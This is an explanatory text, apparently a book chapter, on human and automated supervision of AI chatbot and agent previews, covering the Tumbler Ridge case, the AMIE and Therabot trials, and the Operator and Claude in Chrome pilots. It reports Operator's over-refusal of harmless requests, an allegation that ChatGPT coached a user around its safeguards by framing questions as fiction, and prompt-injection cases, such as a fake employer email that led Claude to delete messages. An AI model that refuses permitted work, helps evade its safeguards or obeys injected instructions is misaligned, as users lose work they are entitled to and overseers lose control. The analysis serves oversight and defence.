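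To check whether reviewers apply the criteria consistently, a company can give some sessions to two people who don't see each other's verdicts. How often they agree is a poor measure of consistency when serious problems are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 sessions and each rates 100 of them serious, but only 60 sessions are on both lists. They agree on 920 sessions, or 92 per cent, even though each rejects 40 of the other's 100 serious cases. If both had picked their 100 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 per cent.

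Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here it is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, which is a good reason to revise the criteria. The two ASTRA raters reached 0.78 on their first ten conversations, which is conventionally considered substantial. Over the whole study, the third rater decided 49 of 800 ratings.

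Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong if, for example, neither knows that the acid in a limescale remover etches marble. For such cases, reviewers need someone with the right training to ask. Spring Health sent its alerts straight to clinicians, which is feasible with ten alerts. With 10,940, a company will want general reviewers to sort them first and pass on the difficult ones. Its criteria should then list the topics that reviewers must always pass on, because they won't always notice when they lack the knowledge to judge a conversation.

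OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such an arrangement for ChatGPT. Trained staff review a flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss it, act on a breach of the rules or send it for closer examination. A limited number of cases go on to an investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with the hard ones. Users can appeal against a ban.

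Reviewing flagged sessions wears people down. At the middle threshold, a reviewer dismisses more than ten false flags for every real problem, and after a morning of this she may dismiss the real one too. A supervisor can measure the effect by slipping known cases into the queue and checking whether reviewers catch fewer of them late in a shift. A stricter threshold makes the job less monotonous but more distressing, because nearly half the flagged sessions then contain real harm. Some categories of material are terrible to read in any quantity, such as the sexual content involving children that the contractor in the AI Dungeon leak had to label.

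Shorter shifts on the worst categories, rotation, blurred images and access to counselling are sensible precautions. They require more staff, so the estimate of reading hours should allow for them from the start. OpenAI's account covers its reviewers' training and the limits on their access, but not their hours, caseload or psychological support.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

After a company finds a session and judges it correctly, it must still decide what to do, and it may have to choose between two serious harms. The best-documented example comes from ChatGPT, which had long been open to the public. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

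In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had debated the case. Some saw a sign of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

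*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (CityNews, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the activity did not indicate an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company also said it tries not to over-enforce, because unannounced police visits to people's homes can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. These are reasonable concerns. Most people who write about violence to a chatbot do not intend to commit it, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will encounter a great many of them. A false flag at this stage sends police to an innocent person, whereas at the earlier stage it took three minutes of a reviewer's time.

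Critics disagreed about which way OpenAI had erred. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*, Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, called the decision "a missed opportunity". Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance arm of the police. Geist (2026) recounts in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that the minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's executives and was disappointed by what they offered, and that the justice minister threatened regulation. Geist argues for more openness about how companies make these decisions instead of more reports to the police.

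Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already knew of Van Rootselaar's history of mental-health problems and had once removed guns from her home, but the guns were later back there. Evidence that she was using a chatbot in connection with violence might or might not have changed their assessment.

O'Leary's letter said OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user planning an attack may never mention the target, the means and the timing to a chatbot. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today. Global News asked exactly when the company had changed the criteria and received no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated detection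 of violence.

The new criteria are in effect a looser threshold, with the same trade-off as in the table. OpenAI will alert the police to more people who are dangerous, but also to more who are harmless. The criteria would have caught this account, but that is weak evidence of how well they work, because OpenAI already knew how the case had ended.

The letter also disclosed a separate detection failure. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. The ban had therefore not kept her off the service. O'Leary promised to improve the detection system too.

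In September 2026, an article in the magazine Mother Jones about the shooter's conversations alleged that ChatGPT had advised her how to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources. If the allegation is true, reviewers had to judge both a user who might be dangerous and a product that had helped her, and banning the account would have dealt only with the user. British Columbia sued OpenAI the same month over its failure to alert the police, and according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, the province also wants the company to release the chat logs.

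Canadian law left the decision to the company. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, points out that proposals to restrict access to chatbots don't specify what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. It describes talks between Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. People who answer to the public would then make the hardest judgements, but more people would read private conversations.

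At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that repeated cases could lead to a temporary suspension. It also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that number. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need to know how many accounts reviewers considered, how many referrals the police thought justified and how many dangerous users the company failed to refer. OpenAI can count the accounts and could ask the police about the referrals. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, the company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six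 months.

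## Stepping into a conversation while it is under way

A reviewer opened the log long after the customer had mixed bleach and vinegar and opened her window. To protect her, a person or an automated system had to act in the minute or two after the chatbot replied, before she reached for the second bottle. Developers can arrange such intervention in several ways, which differ mainly in how long users wait and how many staff the company needs.

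### Ways to step in and what they cost

The most cautious arrangement is for a person to approve every reply before the user sees it. An approver who knew about chlorine gas would have stopped the bad advice before the customer read it. But all other users have to wait for approval too. At 250 words a minute, a 100-word reply takes 24 seconds to read, so a chat with ten replies lasts four minutes longer even if the approver is always free and never hesitates.

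A developer can shorten the wait for human review by holding back only the output that could do harm. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations in which AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, questioned the patient, then sent its possible diagnoses and treatment plan only to a physician. The physician had one document to check per consultation instead of a reply every minute.

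A silent observer watches the chat and steps in only if it goes wrong, so the user doesn't have to wait. However, the observer sees each reply at the same time as the user, and can only try to stop the user from acting on it. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with more control. In ExpandXR, which uses AI characters for exposure therapy, a therapist watches throughout and can make the scene less intense or end it.

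In other products, a person takes over the conversation. The company Hippocratic AI designs its agents to hand over to nurses and limits the agents to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis. A handover works only if a nurse is free, and she has to read the chat before she can reply sensibly, which takes eight minutes if the chat is 2,000 words long.

Software can halt a conversation with nobody on duty. When the mental-health app Clare R detects a safety concern, it directs the user to crisis services and blocks further use of the app. Another program in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues switches from ChatGPT to scripted replies about crisis lines. Software can also withdraw a reply that is already on the screen, although the user may have read it. These measures take effect within seconds, but false flags can trigger them too. Someone who mentions death while grieving for his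 mother could lose access to the app when he most wants to talk.

Finally, staff can contact the user afterwards. The health company Alan requires a physician to rate each reply from its chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. In Spring Health's pilot, Graupensperger and colleagues had clinicians read only flagged transcripts, within two hours. Even 15 minutes would have been too late for the bleach customer, but a day might be soon enough to correct bad advice about a mild rash. A developer therefore has to decide how much delay to accept based on how quickly each kind of harm follows a bad reply.

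### A physician watching every chat

The AMIE study at a Boston clinic is an unusually well-documented case of live supervision. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center typed their symptoms into AMIE, up to five days before seeing a clinician. AMIE asked questions, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

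Seven physicians shared the supervision, with one watching each chat. The patient shared a computer screen over a video call, and the physician's camera and microphone were off. Brodeur and colleagues had trained the supervisors to interrupt under any of four stop criteria:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- significant emotional distress related to the exchange with the AI;
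- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement;
- an explicit request from the patient to end the session.

The third criterion relies heavily on the supervisor's judgment, and Brodeur and colleagues say they kept the criteria flexible on purpose. A broad criterion covers dangers that nobody foresaw, but two supervisors may apply it differently. The household company would benefit from combining it with narrow criteria that a tired supervisor can apply without deliberating, such as stopping whenever a reply recommends mixing two products or a user reports trouble breathing.

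After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment as planned, reviewed all the data to check that the supervision worked, and left the protocol unchanged. After 50 patients, AMIE had become slow, so the team switched its underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting very little loss of quality. The review had covered only the first model. A second pause after the switch would have been sensible, because a supervisor used to how one model behaves may not expect the other's mistakes.

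No supervisor stopped a chat. On three occasions, a supervisor spoke to the patient during or at the end of the chat. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and there was none. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had referred to a past operation as a future one.

The chats could still have had faults even though no supervisor stopped one. Each supervisor talked to the patient straight after the chat and could correct any errors then, so they had little reason to interrupt for a mistake that could wait ten minutes. Physicians who later rated 98 of the transcripts judged the questions about past illnesses inadequate in two cases, about family history in four and about medication in one. A live observer can easily miss an omission like that, because the chatbot might still ask the question later.

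The figure of 100 also covers only patients who finished. Another 14 started, of whom 12 dropped out because of protocol deviations or technical problems. During the chat, the other two turned out to have concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. Their medical charts had given a different reason for the visit. A supervisor therefore needs to be ready for cases that the entry rules were supposed to keep out. Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could be about 3 per cent.

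Five of the seven supervisors agreed to be interviewed about the work. Much of the difficulty came before the chat, when they had to help patients with study passwords, microphone permissions and screen sharing. Once patients had connected, the supervisors mostly observed. Chats with older patients often took longer, because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to report. The supervisors thought AMIE performed at about the level of a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. They worried about how it would judge urgent cases and whether it would add to some patients' anxiety about their health.

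Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement "resource intensive". If the set-up, chat and debrief took 45 minutes per patient, the supervisors spent 75 hours, or 25 hours for each of the three remarks. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screens, which limited who could take part. The participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits.

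### Reading every message within about an hour

Users of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, talked to it at all hours, often in the middle of the night, so a physician could not join every chat by video call. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial in which 106 people received access to Therabot and a control group of 104 did not. Participants had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at risk of an eating disorder.

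Accounts of how humans supervised the Therabot trial differ. A press report reposted in Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* describes a human who monitored every interaction and intervened if a reply was harmful, which could easily be read as live monitoring. The trial paper called the supervision "post-transmission", according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after they were sent and contacted the participant if one was inappropriate.

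In Pushkin's *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), the senior author, Nick Jacobson, recalls that during the first half of the trial he slept little and read every message to and from Therabot, usually within about an hour. Colleagues read them too. The hour is his recollection of his own reading, not a measured average, but it is enough to show that staff reviewed messages after they were sent, though very quickly. A participant could read a bad reply and act on it before any staff member had seen it.

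According to CTBH, the Dartmouth research centre where Therabot's first author works, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each. The rate of staff action is then:

28 actions / (106 people × 260 messages) = 28 / 27,560 ≈ 1.0 per 1,000 user messages

If the average covers only the 95 per cent who used Therabot, the total falls to about 26,200 messages and the rate rises to 1.07.

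Interventions were rare relative to messages, at one action per thousand, but the 28 actions amounted to more than one for every four of the 106 participants. Some people may have needed several. A developer needs the rate per message to plan how much reading staff must do, and the rate per person to plan how many clinicians must be available to make calls.

Jacobson says that Therabot responded appropriately to people in crisis, and that staff contacted them to make sure they had further support. The corrections, by contrast, dealt with faults in its replies. Some participants described symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection in detail and asked how to treat it, and Therabot advised them instead of sending them to a doctor. Jacobson considered the advice fairly reasonable, but the team did not want a therapy chatbot giving it, and contacted everyone concerned to recommend seeing a physician.

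The team had not anticipated this behaviour. It had spent two years looking for risks such as the model encouraging suicide or unhealthy weight loss, and a classifier for those subjects would probably not have flagged a calm conversation about a rash. Staff found the problem because they were reading everything.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller study in which Romanian students used a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude between group counselling sessions. It reports no adverse events or inappropriate replies. The 17 students who completed the programme exchanged a median of 15 messages. If the mean was also 15, they exchanged about 255 messages in all, slightly fewer than one typical Therabot participant sent. At Therabot's rate of intervention, staff would have expected to act about once in every four studies of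 this size, so the lack of reported problems is only weak evidence that this chatbot was safer than Therabot.

### When people decide to interrupt

Even with written stop criteria, a supervisor has to decide whether a conversation has met them yet. She can wait to see where it goes, but she may then step in too late. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models handle a similar choice.

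In one experiment, a small language model played a student working through a problem. A teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait for more or send a single message of help. Four larger models and 25 people acted as teachers. Each person monitored the student on six brain teasers.

| Brain teasers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in which the teacher stepped in | 74% | 94% |
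| Average point at which the teacher stepped in | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in although the student would have succeeded alone | 37% | 72% |

People interrupted less often and much later than the models. They left more successful students alone, but they also left more failing ones alone, like a classifier with a stricter threshold. The student got 24 of the 30 brain teasers wrong without help. If all the brain teasers came up equally often, people would have stepped in on about 83 per cent of these failures and the models on nearly all of them.

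A similar habit would be a problem in live supervision, because if a reply can cause harm within a minute, a supervisor who waits until she is sure may be too late. But the experiment doesn't show that trained supervisors would wait. Its participants were not specialists, had no stop criteria and were watching a simulated student who could not be harmed. Holding back is also often right in teaching, because people learn by struggling with a problem, but a physician who reads that a patient has chest pain has no such reason to wait.

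The student's reasoning also paused until the teacher asked for more, whereas in a live chat the user keeps typing while the supervisor thinks. Real supervisors could therefore be even later to intervene than these participants, or quicker because they know what is at stake. A developer could find out by planting dangerous replies in practice chats and timing how quickly its supervisors stop them.

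The experiment also suggests that a model could raise an early alarm and a person could decide whether it justified an interruption. The person would have to dismiss many alarms, since the models stepped in so readily. The models almost never interrupted a student who would have succeeded when Teo and colleagues showed them the complete reasoning and told them whether the answer was right, but that information isn't available during a live chat.

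When a supervisor stops a chat, the developer also loses evidence of whether the chatbot would have corrected itself in the next turn. The log should therefore show where and why she stepped in. Engineers can have the same version of the chatbot generate its next reply without sending it, but they can't recover how the user would have responded.

### How many people live supervision would take

Few research teams have attempted this kind of supervision. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on mental-health chatbots built on generative AI. They name seven projects with some human oversight while people were using the chatbot, including Therabot and ExpandXR. In one of these, ComPeer, the researchers only kept in contact with participants. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring.

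Some teams may have monitored chats without reporting it, and the review includes few commercial products. Still, only two studies described a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined an adverse event. The lack of reported harm in the other studies is therefore weak evidence that no harm occurred, since perhaps nobody was checking for it. As recently as October 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) described research on clinical oversight of such chatbots as limited.

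Staffing is one obstacle. Suppose each chat produces a new message and reply every two minutes, totaling 150 words. A supervisor who reads 250 words a minute can read 500 words in that time, enough to follow three chats completely with a few seconds left to think. With ten chats, she can read only a third of the text.

| Chats per supervisor | Share of text she can read | Supervisors for 100 chats | Supervisors for 10,000 chats | Supervisors for 1,000,000 chats |
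|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | All | 34 | 3,334 | 333,334 |
| 10 | One third | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

These are the numbers of supervisors on duty at any one moment. An employee who spends 1,600 hours a year watching chats covers less than a fifth of the year's 8,760 hours, so the company needs about 5.5 employees to keep one supervisor on duty at all times. If each supervisor watches three chats and traffic is constant day and night, the company would need about 190 employees for 100 simultaneous chats, 18,000 for 10,000 and 1.8 million for a million. A company could afford 190 employees for a short preview of a medical product, but no company could hire enough people to supervise a million chats at once.

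Olisaeloka and colleagues likewise think that manual review of every interaction, as in the Therabot trial, is unlikely to scale. They suggest having classifiers select conversations for people to review. This would save a great deal of work, but a large product would still need many staff. A million simultaneous chats at the pace above would produce 500,000 user messages a minute. At Therabot's rate, about 500 of those would require staff to act. If each case took 20 minutes, 10,000 people would have to be on duty at all times, even with a perfect classifier that flagged only those 500. The company would need 100 people for 10,000 simultaneous chats and one person for 100.

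A product for the general public would probably need fewer interventions, because Therabot's participants all had significant symptoms or were at high risk, but false alarms from a real classifier would add to the work.

### Whether the results hold without the supervisors

A company could argue that, because trials like these went well, it can release a similar chatbot without supervisors. The argument is stronger for the chatbot's benefits than for its safety.

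In the Therabot trial, scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points in four weeks among people with access, compared with 2.6 points in the control group, according to National Elf Service. Staff made 28 safety interventions and corrections, so at least 78 of the 106 participants received none. These actions are unlikely to account for most of the improvement. But participants knew that staff were reading their messages, which may have made them trust Therabot more or take the exercises more seriously. The control group had neither the chatbot nor staff reading their messages, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

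The safety record depends much more directly on the staff. Without them, 13 inappropriate replies would have gone uncorrected, and nobody would have followed up on the 15 safety concerns. Therabot would still have offered a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line when it detected a risk, but the person in crisis would have had to press it. If a million people used the product in the same way, there would be about 264,000 occasions when the trial's staff would have acted.

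AMIE's results need similar caution because patients rated their satisfaction after a physician had answered their questions and corrected any errors. An unsupervised AMIE might score lower. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that patients knew someone was watching, which probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a model's answers less safe. None of the patients needed emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE would send a real patient to hospital in time. Brodeur and colleagues call for larger trials with close human involvement.

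The Therabot researchers themselves reject the argument. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". He said the trial had shown that a team must be able to intervene, "possibly right away", if a participant is in danger or the chatbot responds badly. In an interview quoted by the Geisel School of Medicine, he explained that nobody can guarantee how a generative model will respond in a given situation. *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, a set of slides about Therabot on the FDA's website, recommends approving purpose-built chatbots with human oversight, an audit trail and continued surveillance once they are on the market.

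This reply creates a problem for the case for building Therabot, which is meant to help people who can't get a therapist. "One of the things that doesn't scale well is humans", as Jacobson put it in MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025), and supervision would draw on the same scarce clinicians. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If one clinician supervised 1,600 Therabot users who behaved like the trial's participants, the users would send 416,000 messages over eight weeks, or more than 10,000 per working day. She could not read them all, but only about 11 cases a day would require action, and at 20 minutes each they would take her three and a half hours. Supervision on that scale is conceivable if software can find those cases, including the kinds of fault that nobody has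 predicted.

Heinz has since described a more modest role for such a chatbot. Valley News (2026) reported in August his example of a patient who leaves a therapy session with an assignment and has a chatbot for company while doing it. The therapist can ask at the next session how it went, but if the chatbot gives bad advice the day after a weekly session, the therapist may not hear of it for six days.

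## Supervising products that take actions as well as talk

An agent that browses websites, writes code or sends messages can cause harm directly, before its user knows anything has gone wrong, whereas bad advice causes harm only if someone follows it.

### What the chat leaves out

Suppose the household company gives its chatbot a web browser and access to customers' email. One customer types, "Cancel Friday's cleaner and order more limescale remover." Four minutes later, the agent replies that it has done both. But she had a house cleaner and a window cleaner booked for Friday, and the agent cancelled the wrong one.

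A reviewer who reads this chat sees a clear request and a polite answer. To find the mistake, she needs a record of the pages the agent opened, the buttons it clicked and the email it sent. If the task produced 40 screenshots and she spends five seconds on each, she needs more than three minutes to check the work behind two lines of chat. An agent that acts every ten seconds for eight hours performs 2,880 actions, which would take her four hours to review at the same pace.

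Watching live is no easier, because the agent can send an email a second after writing it. The customer can return the wrong limescale remover but can't unsend the email. The window cleaner loses a morning's pay, though he never used the product. He didn't agree to join the preview, he has no thumbs-down button, and he may never learn that an agent wrote the message. The company will hear about him only if its customer complains on his behalf.

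Records of actions also expose more private information. An agent that works from screenshots captures whatever is on the screen, including other people's messages in an open inbox. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes how the company handled screenshots for the product of that name, which used a browser on the user's behalf. The authorised staff who could open ordinary chats could also open the screenshots, and OpenAI could take up to 90 days to erase deleted ones. It took no screenshots while users controlled the browser themselves, for instance to type a password, which protected the password but left a gap in the record.

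Employers could see even less. OpenAI gave their compliance staff logs of conversations with the agent but not of its individual actions, so an employer investigating the cancelled window cleaner would have had only the two lines of chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) promises that employers will be able to see both conversations and actions in the successor product, ChatGPT Work.

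### Asking users to approve, or to watch

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before a consequential step, such as paying, sending a message or deleting a file. This makes the user the live supervisor, a job that suits her because she knows what she meant, such as which cleaner, and no employee of the company does. The arrangement works for any number of users without extra staff, but it protects the user only if she reads the question before answering.

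People who get many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too.

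A better test includes a command that users should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, putting a dangerous command disguised as a routine request into each session. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, and only about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89 per cent of the commands. Anthropic was arguing for the classifier when it published these results, and paid testers may care less about the outcome than people working on their own files. But even if ordinary users were three times as attentive, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

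A developer can reduce fatigue by having the agent ask only before steps that are hard to reverse. The household agent could search for limescale remover without asking, but show the customer the cancellation email before sending it. She would be more likely to notice the wrong name if this was her first question of the day rather than her fiftieth.

On sensitive sites, a developer can go further and require the user to watch the agent work. OpenAI called this watch mode and used it on email sites, among others. If the user moved to another page, the agent paused until she came back. OpenAI later released a web browser, Atlas, that also required the user to keep the sensitive tab active. Software can check that the tab is open, but it can't detect whether the user is following the agent's actions. Requiring the user to watch also removes much of the reason to use an agent, since someone who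 has to sit through the whole task could often do it herself.

### Automatic pauses and limits on permissions

A classifier can check each screen the agent sees, or each action it is about to take, and pause the run if something looks wrong. Developers usually let the user decide whether the run may then continue. The user can judge whether an action matches the request but may not recognise an attack. Trained staff could recognise more attacks, but they would have to be on duty around the clock and look at the user's screen, so they mostly review runs afterwards. When OpenAI released its first browsing agent, it planned to combine automated checks with human review to find abuse, and to use its investigators' findings to improve the checks.

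A second model can also take over the approvals. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe such a system for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). Codex runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do most of its work without permission. When it requests to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request. Sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approve everything themselves. The reviewing agent approves around 99 per cent of the requests it sees, a slightly higher share than Claude Code's users approve. To find out whether a reviewer is careful, a developer has to plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, because the approval rate doesn't show this.

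Limits on an agent's permissions work without anyone monitoring it. OpenAI says the sandbox determines where Codex can write files, whether it can reach the network and which locations stay protected. If the household company let its agent draft emails but not send them, the agent could not cancel the wrong cleaner, but the customer would have to send every email. Users often loosen such limits to save time. Codex users, for example, can approve a type of action for a whole session, which lets later actions of that type proceed without further approval.

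A developer can begin a preview with narrow permissions and widen them as evidence accumulates. This is safer than starting with wide permissions, but the developer learns nothing about how the agent would use a permission it doesn't yet have.

### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). Operator used its own web browser, reading screenshots and clicking and typing as a person would. Before the release, red teamers in twenty countries had tried to make it misbehave. They had to avoid causing real harm, so in some cases they used mock websites and emails. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) says the company started with a small group of users whom staff could monitor closely because the red teamers' findings may not capture the worst risks in real use.

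OpenAI also measured ordinary mistakes. It gave a version of the agent without safeguards 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two cases of labels stripped from many emails at once, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication, and the wrong item in a food order. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious mistakes could be between about 2 and 11 per cent.

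OpenAI tested the safeguards separately.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the user before consequential steps | 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action | Asked in 92% of cases where it should have |
| Refusing high-risk tasks, such as bank transactions | An artificially generated set | Refused 94% |
| Training the model to resist hidden instructions | 31 scenarios that had fooled older versions | Fell for 23%, compared with 62% without safeguards |
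| Monitor that pauses the run when it detects hidden instructions | 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions | 99% recall and 90% precision |
| The same monitor during normal use | 13,704 harmless screens | Flagged 46, or 0.34% |

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent, which is optimistic about users. To achieve that reduction when the agent asks for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases where it should, users have to catch about 98 per cent of the mistakes it shows them. Serious mistakes would then fall from 50 to five in every 1,000 tasks. If users caught only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, about 44 would remain. Operator's users probably did better, because a draft email is easier to check than a computer command and nobody had disguised the mistakes. But OpenAI's estimate still depends on how carefully people read, which a developer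 can find out only by observing real users.

The monitor was meant to stop prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. OpenAI's 90 per cent precision figure comes from a test set with many attacks, and precision would be much lower on ordinary web pages, where attacks are rare. False alarms also add up over long tasks. If each harmless screen has a 0.34 per cent chance of triggering a pause, a task with 50 screens has about a 15 per cent chance of at least one. With 10,000 such tasks a day, the monitor would needlessly pause about 1,500. Staff would need 75 hours a day to review these at three minutes each, but users could dismiss the alarms themselves.

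After red teamers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79 to 99 per cent in a day. This speed is a strong argument for a separate monitor, since retraining the main model would normally take much longer. However, if OpenAI measured the improvement on the same attacks that prompted the update, the figure is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect new kinds of attack.

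Operator was deliberately cautious in other ways too. On a standard test for needless refusals, it accepted only 55 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o, the chatbot model at the time. Excessive caution is easier to excuse in a preview than in a finished product, but it means the developer sees less of what the agent would do if it accepted more tasks.

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and kept confirmations and watch mode. On 9 July 2026, it launched ChatGPT Work, which has since replaced ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that the Atlas browser would end on 9 August and that its agent functions were moving into ChatGPT and Codex.

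ChatGPT Work can spend hours on a task using a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the agent keeps working after the user closes her computer. By default, it asks before visiting a new website, and it is designed to ask before steps that are hard to reverse or create a commitment, such as confirming a booking. The guide doesn't mention watch mode, which stopped Operator on sensitive sites when its user looked away. A ChatGPT Work user can leave and return when the agent has a question. That makes the product much more useful, but if the agent fails to recognise that a step needs approval, there may be nobody watching to stop it.

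### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic began its own browser preview in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, who installed an extension that let Claude click buttons and fill in forms in Chrome. Anthropic wanted testers it could trust, without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive set-ups, and advised them to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information. These precautions made serious harm less likely, but they also meant Anthropic would learn less from the pilot about what happens when an ordinary customer checks a bank account online with the agent running.

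Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes the pilot's safeguards. Users chose which websites Claude could access, and Claude asked them before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some categories of site altogether, including financial services, and was starting to test classifiers to detect suspicious instructions.

Anthropic had tested the extension with 123 cases of prompt injection covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. One of these used an email, supposedly from the user's employer, with instructions to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. With the safeguards, the success rate fell to 11.2 per cent. On a separate set of four attack types that exploit features of web browsers, such as hidden form fields, it fell from 35.7 per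 cent to zero.

An 11.2 per cent success rate is still high. If each of the 1,000 testers had faced one such attack, about 112 attacks would have succeeded. This estimate probably overstates the risk in the pilot, because Anthropic ran its tests in a mode where Claude skipped most requests for approval, while testers could keep those requests switched on. Real attacks may also be less skilful than the staged ones. But the success rate was high enough to justify keeping the pilot small, and Anthropic said it wanted to get the rate much closer to zero before a wider release.

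Anthropic opened the Claude in Chrome extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans on 18 December. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the version that ended the preview in 2026. Claude no longer needs approval for every action, although users can still choose to approve actions themselves. A classifier compares each planned action with the user's request and blocks the action if the two don't match. Software also scans web content for attacks before Claude acts on it, and warns Claude to be suspicious or check with the user.

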